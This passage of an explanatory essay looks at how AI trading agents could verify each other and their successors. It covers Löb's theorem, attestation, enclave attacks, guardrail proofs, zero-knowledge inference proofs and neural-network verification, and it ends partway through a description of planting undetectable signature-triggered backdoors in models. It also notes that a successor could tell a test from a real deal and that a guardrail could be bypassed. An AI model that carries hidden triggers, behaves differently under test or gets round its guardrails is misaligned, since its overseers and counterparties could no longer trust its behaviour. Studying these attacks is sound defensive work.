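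Weaver thinks any solution to the problem as posed will probably be artificial in this way, as his own is. He adds the predicate "assertible" to arithmetic, for statements that have a perfect rational justification. If a statement is true, it is assertible, but the system has no general rule for inferring that an assertible statement is true. It also doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. An agent allowed to act on "it is assertible that x is safe" can then use an assistant's report without reading the proof, which closes both gaps in the simpler patch.

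Handing over control is harder, because the old agent has to vouch for all the new agent's judgements at once. Weaver's first agent acts only if it can prove that the act makes it assertible that it is assertible, and so on κ₁ times, that the goal is achieved. The second agent must prove the same with κ₂ repetitions, and each number in the sequence is one less than the number before it. Ordinary whole numbers can't count down for ever, but adding the symbols κ₁, κ₂ and so on is consistent because any finite part of the countdown is possible.

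Weaver's agents all use the same system, and each can approve the next. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, no false statement of arithmetic is provably assertible, even if assertibility is applied repeatedly. Consistency alone isn't enough, because if the underlying system is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, "0 = 1" is provably assertible, and an agent that acts on assertibility could justify anything. Even when the arithmetic is sound, no agent in the chain concludes outright that its successor will reach the goal.

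### Dropping one of Löb's conditions

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence and three facts about provability, so a logic without one of these can avoid the theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies this idea to logics of knowledge and belief, which researchers use to model rational agents. In the most common logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true. If such an agent can think about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies and the agent "knows" every sentence, including contradictions.

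Ahrenbach presents two logics that avoid this result. He argues that a model of a human-like agent can't ban self-reference. Two of the three facts belong to every logic of the standard kind, so the only one left to drop is the assumption that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. Dropping this assumption is plausible for people, but a program that searches for PA proofs can't drop it, because PA proves □X → □□X. If □ stands for something other than provability, the shipyard's agent needs some other reason to believe that what the new agent "knows" is true.

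### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent could settle for being 99 per cent sure that it can trust its successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not show that any agent reasoning this way would approve a successor.

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, described a system that can reason about its own probabilities. If the probability of a statement lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does. It therefore knows its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not exactly. This lack of exact knowledge prevents paradoxes from self-referential sentences, such as a sentence G defined as "the probability of G is below 50 per cent".

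- If the probability were below 50 per cent, the system would be certain of this, and so certain of G. The probability would then be 100 per cent.
- If it were above 50 per cent, the system would be certain that G is false, and the probability would be 0.

The probability of G is exactly 50 per cent, but the system is unsure whether it is exactly that or slightly less. The paper proves that probabilities of this kind exist, but as Demski and colleagues note, computing them isn't feasible.

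*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. A computer can run it, but far too slowly for it to be useful. If the probabilities are betting prices, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. One consequence is a form of self-trust. Given that a later version of the method will assign a probability of 90 per cent to "this order is safe", the present version comes to assign about 90 per cent too. This is a probabilistic counterpart of "whatever my successor proves is true", and it leads to no contradiction.

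The result holds only in the limit, though, and nobody can say how long the method must run before it gives good probabilities for a particular question. Its early probabilities can be almost anything. In a comment under *Working through a small tiling result*, the post's author asks what reason there is to trust that such probabilities are sensible for the safety questions that matter. The method's errors must be finite over an infinite run, but it could still make a serious one on the night the shipyard hands over its copper.

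### Trust as having no wish to modify

Demski and colleagues replace proof with expected utility, the average value of an act's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They also redefine trust: one agent trusts another, relative to a particular set of possible modifications, if it would not prefer to make any of them to the other agent, given the opportunity. This definition suits an agent and its later versions, which share its goals, better than it suits trading partners. The shipyard's agent might rely completely on a counterpart that ships if and only if the shipyard ships, yet still prefer to modify that counterpart to ship its steel for free.

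Even an agent with fixed goals may want to modify its later self, for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. In one of the paper's examples, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45. Under most theories of rational choice, the agent should keep the $10 after heads, so an agent that follows them would want to rewrite itself before the toss to make sure it pays. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this conflict because an agent that follows it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

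In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy for every situation at once. The paper proves that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it decides. The proof is easy because a modification can't achieve anything the best policy doesn't already achieve. But this agent has worked out all its later decisions in advance, and Vingean reflection is supposed to work without that.

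A more realistic version chooses one act at a time, and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent twice chooses between a red and a green button, and can't remember the first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks the other choice is red with probability r, it expects 5r dollars from red and 10(1 − r) from green. Red is better whenever r is above two thirds, so the agent can get stuck with $5, in which case it would gain by rewriting itself.

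The paper's main theorem assumes that such coordination failures don't occur. Suppose the shipyard's agent could lock in tomorrow's choice of haulier tonight. The argument for leaving the choice open goes roughly like this:

1. Locking in a haulier is worth the same as not locking one in and then choosing that haulier tomorrow.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an act tonight and a haulier tomorrow.
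3. The agent expects that, if it leaves the choice to tomorrow's reasoning, it will do at least as well as with that best combination.
4. So locking in a haulier is never strictly better than leaving the choice open.

The agent needs to know only that its decision rule will choose the haulier, not which haulier it will choose, and that is the sort of fact that can be learned from source code. The theorem covers only modifications that change a single later choice, and it depends mostly on the assumption in line 3. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. They call their results mathematical sketches. A proof-based agent can't establish that its successor's conclusions are true. The agent here simply assumes that its successor's choices will be good,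 so the difficulty remains in that assumption.

An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens line 3. If the agent's estimate there is off by at most ε, then locking in a haulier looks better by at most ε, because the proof doesn't amplify the error. The paper then argues that the average error shrinks to zero for an agent that learns over many rounds. This requires either a further assumption about how the agent's choices in different situations depend on each other, or that the agent explore its options.

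The average error can shrink to zero even if large errors never stop, for example if they occur in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Such errors may be tolerable for an agent that picks a haulier every day, but a guarantee about the average gives little assurance to an agent that hands over control once and can't take it back.

### Trusting on evidence

Hardly any real system demands a proof before it trusts another, so one might object that the Löbian obstacle concerns only hypothetical agents. Fallenstein and Soares also doubted that real agents would act only on proofs, but they studied proofs because they had no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

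The history of self-improving software supports the objection. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it proves that the change is beneficial. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that practical systems have given up this requirement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code but depends on external benchmarks to judge its changes. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well a version's descendants will do in the long run. Such systems never need to prove "□X → X", so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them.

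Evidence about a system comes from versions and situations that already exist, while the relying party needs to know what a different system will decide later. A benchmark contains only the tasks somebody thought of. A more capable successor may find options its predecessor never considered, including ways to tell a test from a real deal, and the predecessor's clean record doesn't show how the successor will use them. Demski and colleagues add that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences. Asking the system to judge its own changes isn't dependable either. Zhang and colleagues report that language models that revise their own work typically stop improving after a few rounds, and that flawed self-assessment can reinforce their mistakes.

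Relying on evidence also requires more and more testing over a long chain of successors, because even small chances of failure add up. A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* suggests reducing the permitted chance of failure with each generation. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every time, the total stays below 2 per cent however long the chain is. But the first successor would then need to pass about 300 tests without a failure, and the number doubles with each generation. The tenth would need more than 150,000, and the twentieth more than 150 million.

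The objection is therefore right that agents can trust each other without overcoming the Löbian obstacle, but their trust then rests on a forecast, which is weakest when the successor differs most from anything tested. Weaver suggests keeping proofs and avoiding most of the difficulty by letting the second agent think but not act. The shipyard could replace the part of its agent that looks for deals as often as it likes, while leaving the part that checks proofs and releases copper unchanged. The old checker would then have to judge only one proof at a time. The drawback is that the new agent can do only what it can justify to the old checker in a proof short enough for the checker to read.

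## Knowing which program is running

A proof about the cable maker's program protects the shipyard only if the cable maker runs that program. A compiler first translates the published source code into an executable, a file of instructions that a processor can run. A machine then loads the executable, and the running program produces a release order. A dishonest owner, or someone who has broken into the owner's computers, can substitute something else at any of these steps.

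### From source to executable

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that a compiler can betray people who have read every line of the source. He did it in three steps:

1. He changed the source of the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that opened any account.
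2. He added a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiled a C compiler, it inserted both changes into the result.
3. He compiled this source once and then removed both changes from it.

The source code of the login program and the compiler was now clean. But the executable compiler still added the secret password to the login program, and it passed both changes on to every new compiler. The same trick could turn a FairBot into a program that always keeps its steel, even though the proof about FairBot's source would still be valid.

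In 2020, attackers altered the software company SolarWinds' network software by breaking into the computer that compiled it and swapping one source file during compilation. About 18,000 customers received the altered program, but anyone who read the company's stored source code would have found nothing wrong.

Reproducible builds would expose a switch like that. Normally, two people who compile the same source get slightly different files, because the compiler records the time or the name of a folder. A reproducible build removes such differences, so everyone who uses the same source and the same compiler gets an identical file. Debian, a large Linux distribution, can build the great majority of its packages this way. The shipyard could then compile the cable maker's source itself and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the cable maker's executable. A hash is a short number calculated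 from a file, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to find two files that share one. If the cable maker used a doctored compiler, the two hashes would differ.

This doesn't help if a third party has tampered with the compiler that both companies use, since both would then produce the same bad file. In 2005, David A. Wheeler developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling. The test needs the suspect compiler S, its source code s, and a second compiler T, preferably from an unrelated team.

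1. Compile s with T. The result, S₁, has different machine code from S because T translates differently, but it should behave as s describes.
2. Compile s again, this time with S₁. Call the result S₂.
3. Compare S₂ with S. If S is honest, both come from compiling s with a compiler that behaves as s describes, so they should be identical.

If S contains Thompson's trick, S₂ will differ from it unless T contains a matching trick. T can have many other faults, as long as they don't affect this compilation. Wheeler applied the test to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. A match shows only that S corresponds to s, so somebody still has to read s.

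A verified compiler comes with a proof that its output behaves as the source code specifies. The best known is CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues. When Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on randomly generated programs in 2011, they reported more than 325 bugs to the compilers' developers. In about six years of processor time, they found no case where the verified part of CompCert mistranslated a program. However, an ordinary compiler has to translate CompCert itself, and that compiler could contain Thompson's trick. The developers of CakeML, a compiler for a relative of the language ML, avoided this problem by running the compiler on its own source code inside a proof system, so their theorem covers the compiler's executable.

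The shipyard could also avoid relying on the compiler by asking for a proof about the executable, as Necula's recipients did. A program built by a doctored compiler would then fail the check. None of these methods reveals behaviour hidden in the published weights of a neural network, because training puts it there before any compiler runs.

### From executable to machine

The shipyard now knows the hash of the right executable and needs evidence that the cable maker's machine has loaded it. Remote attestation provides this if the machine has a protected area, often called an enclave, whose contents the rest of the machine can't read or alter. It works as follows:

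1. The chip's manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check signatures made with it.
2. When the enclave loads a program, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
3. The shipyard's agent sends a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The program generates a key pair of its own. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement, the challenge and the program's public key.
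5. The shipyard's agent checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and checks that the measurement and the challenge are the right ones.
6. It encrypts all further messages with the program's public key, so that only the measured program can read them.

Without the challenge, the cable maker could run the right program once, save the signed statement and send it again next week while running a different program. Without the public key, it could forward the challenge to a machine running the right program, return that machine's answer and then conduct the deal from another machine.

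A measurement identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does. Even correcting a spelling mistake changes the measurement completely, so the shipyard would need a new hash for every version. CliqueBot is fragile in the same way. One solution is to measure a small loader that runs a program only after checking a proof about it. The shipyard then needs only the loader's hash, and the cable maker can change its trading program, or keep it secret, as long as each version comes with a proof. The proposal for Proof-Carrying Contracts also combines proofs with attested execution.

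### Physical attacks on the enclave

Attestation depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. In October 2025 researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the other two cost less than $1,000. Between them the attacks affected enclaves from Intel and AMD, and TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted signing keys. Someone with such a key can sign a statement that a program is running in an enclave while running a different program outside one.

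The manufacturers replied that they don't design these products to withstand attackers with physical access. That limit is reasonable for a company that rents a server and worries about other tenants, but the shipyard wants protection from the machine's owner, who has unlimited physical access. In the copper swap, the cable maker earns €1,000 more by keeping the steel than by making an honest exchange, so one deal would roughly cover the cost of the equipment. The extracted key would then work in later deals until the manufacturer revoked it.

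Both agents could run on machines in a data centre that neither company owns. The shipyard would then have to know that the signature came from a machine there, since someone who had extracted a key could produce a valid signature anywhere. It would also have to trust whoever runs the data centre.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects such enclaves to be good enough for commercial models, but thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China. For deals between states, Harack proposes that each side compute on its own hardware, which also produces cryptographic commitments, short values that fix the data without revealing it. Each side later takes its data to a neutral data centre that both oversee. There, the commitments show that the data is the original, and the other side runs its tests on it. Only the results leave the building.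 The tests can also stay secret, so the tested side can't prepare for them. Harack thinks a robust version would take a few years of research and engineering. The arrangement would suit a treaty, where discovering a breach next month is still useful, but not the shipyard, which has to decide tonight.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation on a working AI agent in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's messages or actions and blocks the ones that break a rule. A developer can advertise a guardrail but leave it out, and users of an online agent cannot tell. The developer may also be unwilling to publish the agent because its instructions are a trade secret.

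The paper's solution is to publish the guardrail and keep the agent private. A public wrapper program contains the guardrail and handles all of the agent's input and output. The enclave measures the wrapper at startup, and the developer's agent is loaded afterwards as secret data. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and a hash of the user's message and the answer. The protocol has no separate challenge because the user's message ties the statement to that exchange.

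The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and replies to people on platforms such as Telegram. It ran in an enclave on a server rented from Amazon, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its language model. One guardrail was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and the other was Loki, which looks up factual claims on the web. The team then simulated three kinds of cheating, and the check caught every attempt. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100 and the answer shown to the user in another 100.

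Running in the enclave made each step between 25 and 38 per cent slower. Jin and colleagues put the average at 34 per cent, although the plain mean of their four measurements is 30. A fact check took 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0. Producing the signed statement added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The enclave increased the price far more than the running time, because it has to hold the whole system in memory and so needs a larger server. That server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $138 over a 30-day month, while an ordinary server that could run the agent cost $0.0104 an hour, or about $7.50 a month. The extra expense matters much more to a hobbyist than to a trading company.

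The paper warns against presenting the result as a proof of safety. Llama Guard caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe messages in the test, so a valid proof can accompany a harmful answer. Publishing the guardrail also lets a malicious developer search in private for answers that get past it. The agent itself is unmeasured, and if the wrapper has a flaw, the agent might run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest restricting the secret part to text instructions that can't execute. They also want users to insist on guardrails the research community considers best practice, since few users can judge a guardrail from its code.

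Two details of the experiment weaken the proof further. First, GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard both ran on outside services that the wrapper called over the internet, so the measurement covers the code that called Llama Guard but not Llama Guard itself. The paper leaves users to decide whether to trust such services. Second, in the version that lets the agent offer proofs in a chat, the signed hash covers only the answer. In the paper's example, the agent advises a user against putting $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The signed statement shows that this advice passed through the guardrail, but not which question it answered. If an agent's whole answer were "Yes, ship tonight", a dishonest owner could attach an old statement to a new question, unless the recipient noticed the old date on it.

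The design would be more useful for the copper swap with a stricter wrapper. The public part could contain the rule that the cable maker sends its release order whenever the shipyard sends its own, and the private part could be any language model the cable maker chooses for bargaining. A proof about the rule would then only need to cover a few lines of ordinary code.

### From program to output

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, without trusted hardware. The cable maker publishes a commitment to its model's weights. Later it sends an answer with a proof that the committed model produced this answer from this input. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

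Checking such a proof takes much less work than running the model. Most of the computation in a language model consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose the cable maker claims that C = AB, where all three are n × n matrices of whole numbers modulo a large prime p. Recomputing AB in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut in the 1970s:

1. Choose a vector r of n random numbers modulo p.
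2. Compute Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr. This takes 3n² multiplications.
3. Accept the claim if A(Br) = Cr.

If the claim is false, the matrix D = C − AB has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. The test passes only if Dr = 0. Whatever the other entries of r are, exactly one value of the jth entry makes row i of Dr equal 0, so the test misses the error with probability at most 1/p. For n = 4,096, the test needs about 1,400 times fewer multiplications than computing AB directly. Proof systems for neural networks use related but more complex tests, which also hide the matrices from the checker.

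Producing the proof is the slow part. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues presented zkLLM, which took under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025 zkGPT reported less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019 with a little over 100 million parameters. zkPyTorch, also from 2025, reported 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, an answer of 500 tokens would take almost 21 hours.

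A wait of 15 minutes is acceptable for a deal that closes at midnight. But the largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters, and if zkLLM's proving time grew in proportion to model size, proving one pass through such a model would take about 19 hours. This is why Jin and colleagues call zero-knowledge proofs prohibitive and use enclaves. An agent could also do most of its reasoning without proof, then have a small model make the final decision to ship and prove only that step.

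A less demanding check is for the shipyard, or an auditor with access to the weights, to rerun the model on a random sample of decisions and compare the answers. As with tests, 300 checks would probably expose a cable maker that cheats in 1 per cent of its decisions. But if it makes 10,000 decisions and cheats only in the one that matters, the same number of checks would have a 3 per cent chance of catching it.

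Repeating a run exactly is also hard, because the same model can give different numbers on different hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. Chips of different designs add in different orders, and even a single chip may change the order when it handles more requests at once. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference like this decides which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then change too.

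For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely word, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on how many requests arrived together, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the model ran more slowly. This fixes the problem on one type of hardware, but an auditor with different chips would still have to accept small differences, which could let a cheat go undetected. Cai and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that a compressed copy served in place of the original model is hard to detect from its answers alone.

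Zero-knowledge proofs avoid rounding differences because they use whole numbers, for which the order of addition doesn't matter. The developers have to convert the model to whole numbers first, and the converted model can occasionally choose a different word from the original. The proof applies to the converted model, so the cable maker must act on that model's answer, even if it normally serves customers with the original.

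### Other programs, and tomorrow's program

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs both establish that a certain program did something, but neither rules out that another program also acts for the cable maker. The cable maker's attested agent may sign the release order, and a second program on a machine unknown to the shipyard may then cancel it.

In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way to rule out a second program on very small devices. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's memory, then asks for a value that the device can calculate only if it has kept all the data. Storing the data overwrites any hidden program. A similar idea for larger computers is to keep all their spare processing power busy with puzzles whose answers are easy to check. Both methods require the verifier to know how much memory or processing power the other side has, but a company can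 rent more within minutes, and one that has found a faster way to solve the puzzles will have processing power left over.

It is more practical to limit what the other programs can do. Suppose the attested agent generates a signing key inside the enclave, and the warehouse releases or withholds steel only on orders signed with that key. The cable maker can then run any other programs it likes, because none of them can order the warehouse to release or withhold the steel. The shipyard now relies on the warehouse to follow the rule, and on nobody else having a claim to the same steel. It can check both in the usual ways, as it would with any warehouse and contract.

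The program may also change after the shipyard has checked it. The measurement describes what the enclave contained when the program started. An attacker could later exploit a bug in the program without changing the measurement, or the owner could shut the program down and start a different one. For a quick deal, the agents can attest and exchange orders in one session, which leaves little time for a switch. For a longer deal, the hardware can encrypt the signing key so that only a program with the same measurement can use it. A replacement program could not then sign orders.

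But if nobody can replace a program, nobody can repair it, so most owners would want a rule for updates. The shipyard would have to read that rule along with the rest of the code. If the rule accepts any version that the cable maker has signed, the attestation gives the shipyard no more assurance than the cable maker's word. If it accepts any version with a valid proof of the promised property, the shipyard is protected as long as the property is strong enough. An agent that has to approve successors based on general trust in their reasoning faces the Löbian obstacle. No rule in the code can keep the machine switched on, so the agreement also has to state what happens to the copper if the cable maker's agent stops responding.

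### Building a new agent together

If an existing agent is hard to check, the two sides could build a new one and watch each other do it. Wei Dai sent a message called "prove your source code" to the SL4 mailing list on 14 July 2008 and another called "trade or merge?" two days later, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. Wei Dai developed the idea in *An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation*, posted on LessWrong on 31 July 2009, building on a suggestion by Tim Freeman. In Freeman's version, an AI proves its source code by agreeing to be replaced. Both sides monitor the construction of a new machine that runs the published code. The old AI then gives the new one all its resources and shuts down. In Wei Dai's version, the two AIs bargain over a joint program, build one machine to run it, and both hand over their resources. Wei Dai called this secure joint construction.

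In the discussion around the post, Wei Dai described a game that illustrates the idea. A construction service accepts a program from each player and builds one machine for each distinct program. Each player may then transfer its resources to a machine, which makes that player's moves from then on. Suppose the shipyard and the cable maker both submit a program that ships both loads if both players have transferred their goods to it, and otherwise keeps what it has. If both transfer, each nets 2. If the cable maker holds back its steel, the machine keeps the copper, so neither side gains by holding back. The payoffs are the same as with CliqueBot, but here the owners agree on the program's text before the service builds the machine.

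With joint construction, nobody has to understand the old agents. They may be neural networks that no one can interpret, or they may be lying about their code, but neither matters once the new machine holds the goods. Joint construction also removes an advantage of moving first, because neither side is committed until both are. If the cable maker could instead prove its source code to the shipyard whenever it liked, it might rewrite its agent to ship only 60 per cent of the time, on condition that the shipyard always ships, and then prove that. The shipyard would have to choose between an expected payoff of 0.8 and nothing.

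With a joint program, neither side has to find out what a machine under the other's control is running. Both watched the program being loaded on neutral ground, and neither had more control over it than the other. But each side now has to trust the new agent instead of the old one. They still need to know that it has the property they want, and writing it together doesn't make that any easier to prove.

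A harder problem is that the two sides may not be able to see sabotage while they watch. Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that someone can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of some of its transistors, which leaves its visible layout the same. Two sides that suspect each other of this would have to agree on a chip factory before they could agree on a program. Wei Dai assumed the necessary technology for the sake of argument and acknowledged that it would be costly. The new machine also controls only what the two sides hand over. A partner that secretly keeps a second warehouse, or a copy of its old self, can go on acting alone, so each side still needs to know what else the other is running. This is a serious problem for a merger meant to end a rivalry, though it matters little for a deal over two tonnes of steel.

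A company is unlikely to dissolve its trading agent for one load of copper, but it could submit a small program that is valid for only one deal. Both companies' programs could then run in an enclave on a third party's server, which would reveal only the outcome. Current hardware can do this, provided both companies trust the server's operator. But an operator they trust that much could simply hold the copper and the steel until both have arrived. The joint program is worth the trouble for agreements that an escrow agent can't carry out, for example because they run for years or depend on information that neither side will show to an outsider.

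## When the program is a neural network

Attestation can show which file the cable maker's machine has loaded. If the file contains a neural network, the shipyard can read every number in it and still not know whether the agent will ship the cable.

The code that runs a language model is short. About 700 lines of C are enough to run Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The same lines would run a model that always ships the steel and one that never does, because the difference is in the weights. Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years and reveal little, since no single weight stands for "ship the steel". In a short LessWrong post, Marcellino wrote that it isn't clear anyone could compute proofs about a neural network, although forum writers often imagine superintelligent systems proving things about each other's source code. One reply doubted that superintelligent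 systems would still be neural networks.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Proofs about neural networks do exist. They usually concern one standard question, which is whether every input in a given region produces an output in a given output region.

Suppose the cable maker's agent is a network with two inputs, both between 0 and 1. One is c, its confidence that the shipyard has released the copper, and the other is s, the price of steel. It has two hidden units:

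- h₁ = max(0, 2c − s)
- h₂ = max(0, c − s)

The output is h₁ − h₂, and the agent ships if the output is above 0. The function max(0, …) is called a ReLU, and many networks use it. The shipyard wants a proof that the agent ships whenever c is at least 0.8, whatever steel costs.

The simplest method, interval bounds, carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network:

1. 2c − s is at least 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 and at most 2, so h₁ lies between 0.6 and 2.
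2. c − s is at least −0.2 and at most 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The output is therefore at least 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and at most 2.

This doesn't settle the question, because the lower bound is negative. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires the highest steel price, with the highest h₂, which requires the lowest price. Splitting the price range in half and repeating the calculation reduces the error.

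| | s from 0 to 1 | s from 0 to 0.5 | s from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.6 to 2 | 1.1 to 2 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| h₂ | 0 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Output | −0.4 to 2 | 0.1 to 1.7 | 0.1 to 1.5 |

In both halves the output is at least 0.1, so the agent always ships in this region and the proof is complete.

The shipyard also wants to know whether the agent's choice depends on the shipyard's, so it checks whether the agent keeps its steel whenever c is at most 0.2. One counterexample is enough to show that the agent does not always keep it. If c is 0.1 and steel costs 0, the output is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the agent ships although it has almost no reason to think that the copper is coming.

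### Why larger networks are hard

A verifier can also split on the hidden units. If h₂ is above 0, the output simplifies to c, which is at least 0.8. If h₂ is 0, the output equals h₁, which is at least 0.6. These bounds are exact, but every unit can double the number of cases, so a network with n units may need 2ⁿ of them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype system that warns drones of collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units, so splitting on all of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

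The paper also states that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows the difficulty. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C)) equals 1 when the condition "A or B or not C" holds and 0 when it doesn't. A network can add up thousands of such expressions, and a few more units can penalise inputs other than 0 and 1. Finding out whether the network's output can reach the maximum then amounts to solving the puzzle.

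With proof-carrying code, the cable maker could do the search, however long it took, but the proof it sent might still have to be enormous. A violating input is short and easy to check, but a proof that none exists cannot always be short, unless another widely held belief about computation is wrong.

The result concerns the worst case, though. As with Rice's theorem, the owner can choose a network that is easier to verify. Katz and colleagues delayed splitting units as long as possible and found that many never needed to be split. They proved, for example, that the ACAS Xu networks always report a clear path if the other aircraft is far enough away.

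### The 2026 verification competition

Some of the ACAS Xu proofs originally took days. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of about two minutes per question. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Across the regular track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions. It works much like the hand calculation above, but it uses tighter bounds than plain intervals and handles many cases at once on a graphics processor.

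The largest network for which the winner proved all the properties was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and 18 properties, which concern changes to an image's pixels. The largest open-weight language models have some 7,000 times as many weights, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner proved only 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers, which are the same type of network as language models but have only about 70,000 weights each. These transformers had two or three layers, and each of their properties allowed the pixels to change by at most 1/255 of their range.

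In the competition's language benchmark, a proof covers only one part of the system. The benchmark has two safety tasks for chatbots, one of which is to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with about 4,000 weights then classifies. The verifier has to determine whether every list within a box around the rewordings of a sentence gets the right label. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, and in 662 of them some list in the box got the wrong label. The proof doesn't cover the language model, so even when every list in the box gets the right label, there is no guarantee for a rewording that the model places outside the box.

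For a trading agent built on a large language model, the first difficulty is defining the input region formally. "The shipyard has released its copper" describes a set of possible conversations, and nobody has a formula for that set, whereas small changes to an image are much easier to define.

Owners can train networks to make proofs easier, but this makes the networks less accurate. One network in the competition, trained this way to classify small colour photographs, was right on 84 per cent of test images, and verifiers could prove that 66 per cent would stay right if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. Ordinary networks get more than 95 per cent of these images right.

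A relying party also has reason to doubt a verifier's results. The organisers counted at least one answer as wrong from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. A tool called Act, which finished tenth, reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties. The organisers accept such a claim unless somebody produces a counterexample, and the people who proposed this benchmark had already removed the images for which counterexamples were easy to find. On another image benchmark, Act proved 35 properties and the winner proved 127, so Act's perfect score on the vision transformers is somewhat suspect. The organisers say that one of their longer-term goals is for tools to produce proofs that others can check. Until tools do so, the cable maker's statement that a verifier approved its network is weaker evidence than a proof.

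### Triggers that no efficient inspection finds

The networks discussed so far are hard to verify even though nobody tried to make them so. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers an owner or trainer who hides something on purpose. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get whichever decision it wants by changing a few digits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount.

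Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key that produces signatures and a public key that checks them. The trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the network:

1. The check treats one part of each input as a message and the low-order digits as a possible signature of it.
2. If the signature is invalid, which it almost always is, the original network decides.
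3. If it is valid, the check overrides the network.

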